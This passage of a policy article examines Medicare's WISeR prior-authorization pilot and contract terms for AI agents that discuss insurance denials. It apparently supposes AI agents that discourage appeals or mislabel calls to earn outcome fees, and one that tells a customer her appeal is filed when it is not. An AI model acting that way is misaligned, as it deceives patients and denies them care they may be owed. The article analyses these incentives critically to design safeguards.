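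CMS has a much stronger argument about the need for review. The WISeR treatments cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, and skin substitutes made up 83% of that, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Average spending on each skin-substitute service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. Unnecessary treatment can harm patients as well as the budget, and doctors paid per procedure have their own financial interest. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, said the purpose was to stop unscrupulous doctors and "not to deny care," according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

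That argument supports having someone check the requests, but not paying the checker more for refusing them. CMS also oversees Medicaid managed care, where federal rules forbid such incentives to deny necessary care. The agency could pay WISeR vendors a fixed amount per review and judge them on accuracy. It would then have to pay them even when they found no waste, and they would have less reason to look for it.

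### The first results

Two WISeR vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, which serves Washington, denied more requests than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS sent at least four of the six vendors a request for information or for a corrective plan in the same period. Those letters concerned delays, technical failures and poor communication, so they do not establish that the denials were wrong.

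The early figures from Texas are more favorable to human review. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there received initial approval, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. If both figures cover the same requests, physicians approved about 58% of the cases that reached them (22 of every 38). They were evidently not denying requests automatically, even though each approval cost the vendor a possible payment. These figures don't establish whether the remaining 16% were correctly denied, and other vendors may work differently.

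The incentive does not explain everything the vendors did. About a month before the launch, Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished. It said it would automatically approve every request until the software had the necessary functions, although approvals would earn it nothing. Some of the pilot's early problems probably came from a rushed start and would have occurred under any method of payment.

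Delays are better documented than wrongful denials, although much of the evidence comes from critics. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. Approvals took 15 to 20 days in April, according to figures from the University of Washington's medical system published by the Office of Sen. Cantwell. Before WISeR, they took three days for standard cases and one day for urgent ones. The hospital's figures may differ from the vendor's because the two may start counting at different points, and Washington may be worse than other states. But for an urgent case, the gap between two days and two weeks is too large to dismiss as a difference in counting.

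A delay can also have the effect of a denial without appearing in the denial statistics. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who gets regular injections for back pain, told KFF Health News that he had to make an additional long trip to the clinic because of the program. When the clinic wanted him to come a third time to fill out a form, he did not go. The vendor earns nothing from a missed treatment like this unless the clinic submitted a request and the vendor denied it. Without a denial, there is also no decision to appeal.

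The best evidence so far on the use of care is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, described in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared changes in the six WISeR states with those in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Relative to other states, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and visits for the other WISeR treatments fell by 19.5%. The researchers saw no significant change in services that don't yet need approval, according to TechTarget, which makes it more likely that the new reviews caused the declines.

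Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the payment method, because all six states got prior authorization, new software and vendors paid from savings at the same time. A flat fee might have produced the same decline. To test that, CMS would have to pay some vendors per review and others per denial, preferably assigning them at random, and have independent doctors judge a sample of cases from each group.

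Nobody outside the program has enough information to judge its appeals. In June 2026, 31 House Democrats asked CMS for figures on denials, appeals and overturned decisions, and asked when it would share its first audit (Becker's, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In their letter, they complained that the agency had released no comprehensive data and requested answers by July 15 (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). No appeal results appear to have become public since then. Doctors in Washington said that appeals could take weeks (Fu, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*), but a few doctors' accounts are not enough to calculate how often denials are overturned.

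Congress may end the pilot before better figures are available. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the program to lawmakers before starting it. Representative Suzan DelBene has sponsored a bill to roll back the pilot.

### Contract terms that could protect appeals

An insurer can remove much of the vendor's financial stake in whether customers appeal by paying a fixed price for each conversation about an adverse decision instead of an outcome fee. The price would be the same whether the customer accepts the denial, files an appeal or asks for a person. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* already lists both options, at $2 per conversation or $2 per resolution. For the 1,000 customers in the example, the total would be $2,000 in every case at the flat price. At the price per resolution, the insurer would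 pay roughly $1,800 if the agent did not mention appeals and $1,200 if it transferred everyone who objected.

The flat price costs the insurer more and gives the vendor less reason to improve the agent. It may also pay the vendor more when the agent makes people call twice, so the insurer should count several calls about the same denial as one conversation. The two companies would need to identify these conversations by the customer's claim, because the agent could otherwise return a call to the outcome fee by labeling it "billing question".

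Requiring vendors to repay their fees for reversed denials, as WISeR already does, is less strict than it sounds. At the 2024 appeal and reversal rates in Medicare Advantage, a vendor paid for every denial would have kept about 91% of its fees after repaying those for reversed denials. At the appeal rate on HealthCare.gov, it would have kept almost 99.9%.

The repayment would have to be larger than the fee to deter wrong denials. If a vendor receives a fee *F* for each wrong denial and a share *s* of them is reversed, it breaks even when it repays *F*/*s* per reversal. At the rate in the inspector general's 2022 audit, about 21%, that is nearly five times the fee. This calculation ignores the vendor's costs and reputation, but it shows why returning the original fee is a weak penalty when most mistakes go uncontested.

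If the same vendor also runs the agent that talks to patients, a larger repayment would give it even more reason to keep them from appealing, because it would lose money on every successful appeal. An insurer could avoid this by using different vendors to decide claims and to talk to patients, or by basing repayments on errors found in a random audit. If 10% of the audited denials were wrong, the vendor would owe money for 10% of all its denials, so discouraging appeals would not reduce the bill.

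Paying for handoffs removes the vendor's penalty for involving a person, but the contract has to define a handoff carefully. Under Fin's terms, the destination may be "a human or a workflow," so the vendor can earn the fee when its agent sends Margaret's daughter to another automated process. An insurer could pay only when a staff member with authority to reopen the case picks it up, or when the appeals department issues a case number. The fee should also apply when the customer asks for a person first, because otherwise the vendor would lose money on the customers most determined to contest a decision.

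Paying a fee for every transfer could lead to the opposite abuse, in which an agent sends people to staff after barely trying to help them. The insurer would notice that quickly because its queues would grow. Missing appeals don't add to any queue, so paying for too many transfers is the easier mistake to find and correct.

These terms work only if there are records that the vendor doesn't control. Zendesk already shows clients which tier it assigned to each conversation and why. In a dispute, Salesforce can provide counts and full transcripts to show that it applied its billing rules correctly, according to Martin. A transcript may prove that a customer was silent for two hours, but that only shows that the bill was correct. An auditor for the insurer would have to match the closed conversations with later phone calls, emails and appeals from the same customers, and check a sample of the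 rest for objections that the agent didn't record.

If the agent can act in the company's systems, the auditor should also compare its promises with the account records. If the agent tells a customer that her appeal is on its way but never files it, she may leave satisfied and wait for weeks. The conversation would still count as resolved under most of the definitions above.

The auditor should not work for the vendor, but an auditor paid by the insurer is not independent of the insurer, and both companies may gain when a patient gives up. A regulator, or an auditor who reports to one, would be a better choice for checking missed appeals, while the insurer's own staff could check the invoices. The buying advice in Mitchell's article mostly concerns discounts, renewals and the price of extra volume, but the article also recommends that buyers define which situations count as a successful outcome.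 An insurer could use that negotiation to exclude denials from the definition.

The effect of any of these terms is uncertain. The study of WISeR measured how much care patients received, not how many appealed, and the vendors' pages contain no appeal rates, so the claim that outcome-based pricing reduces appeals is a prediction from incentives. The prediction is plausible because former naviHealth staff said targets had strongly influenced their work, but a software vendor with little control over the agent's instructions might behave the same under any contract. An insurer could test the prediction by introducing paid handoffs in some regions a few months before others, keeping the agent's instructions the same, and comparing appeals per 1,000 denials.
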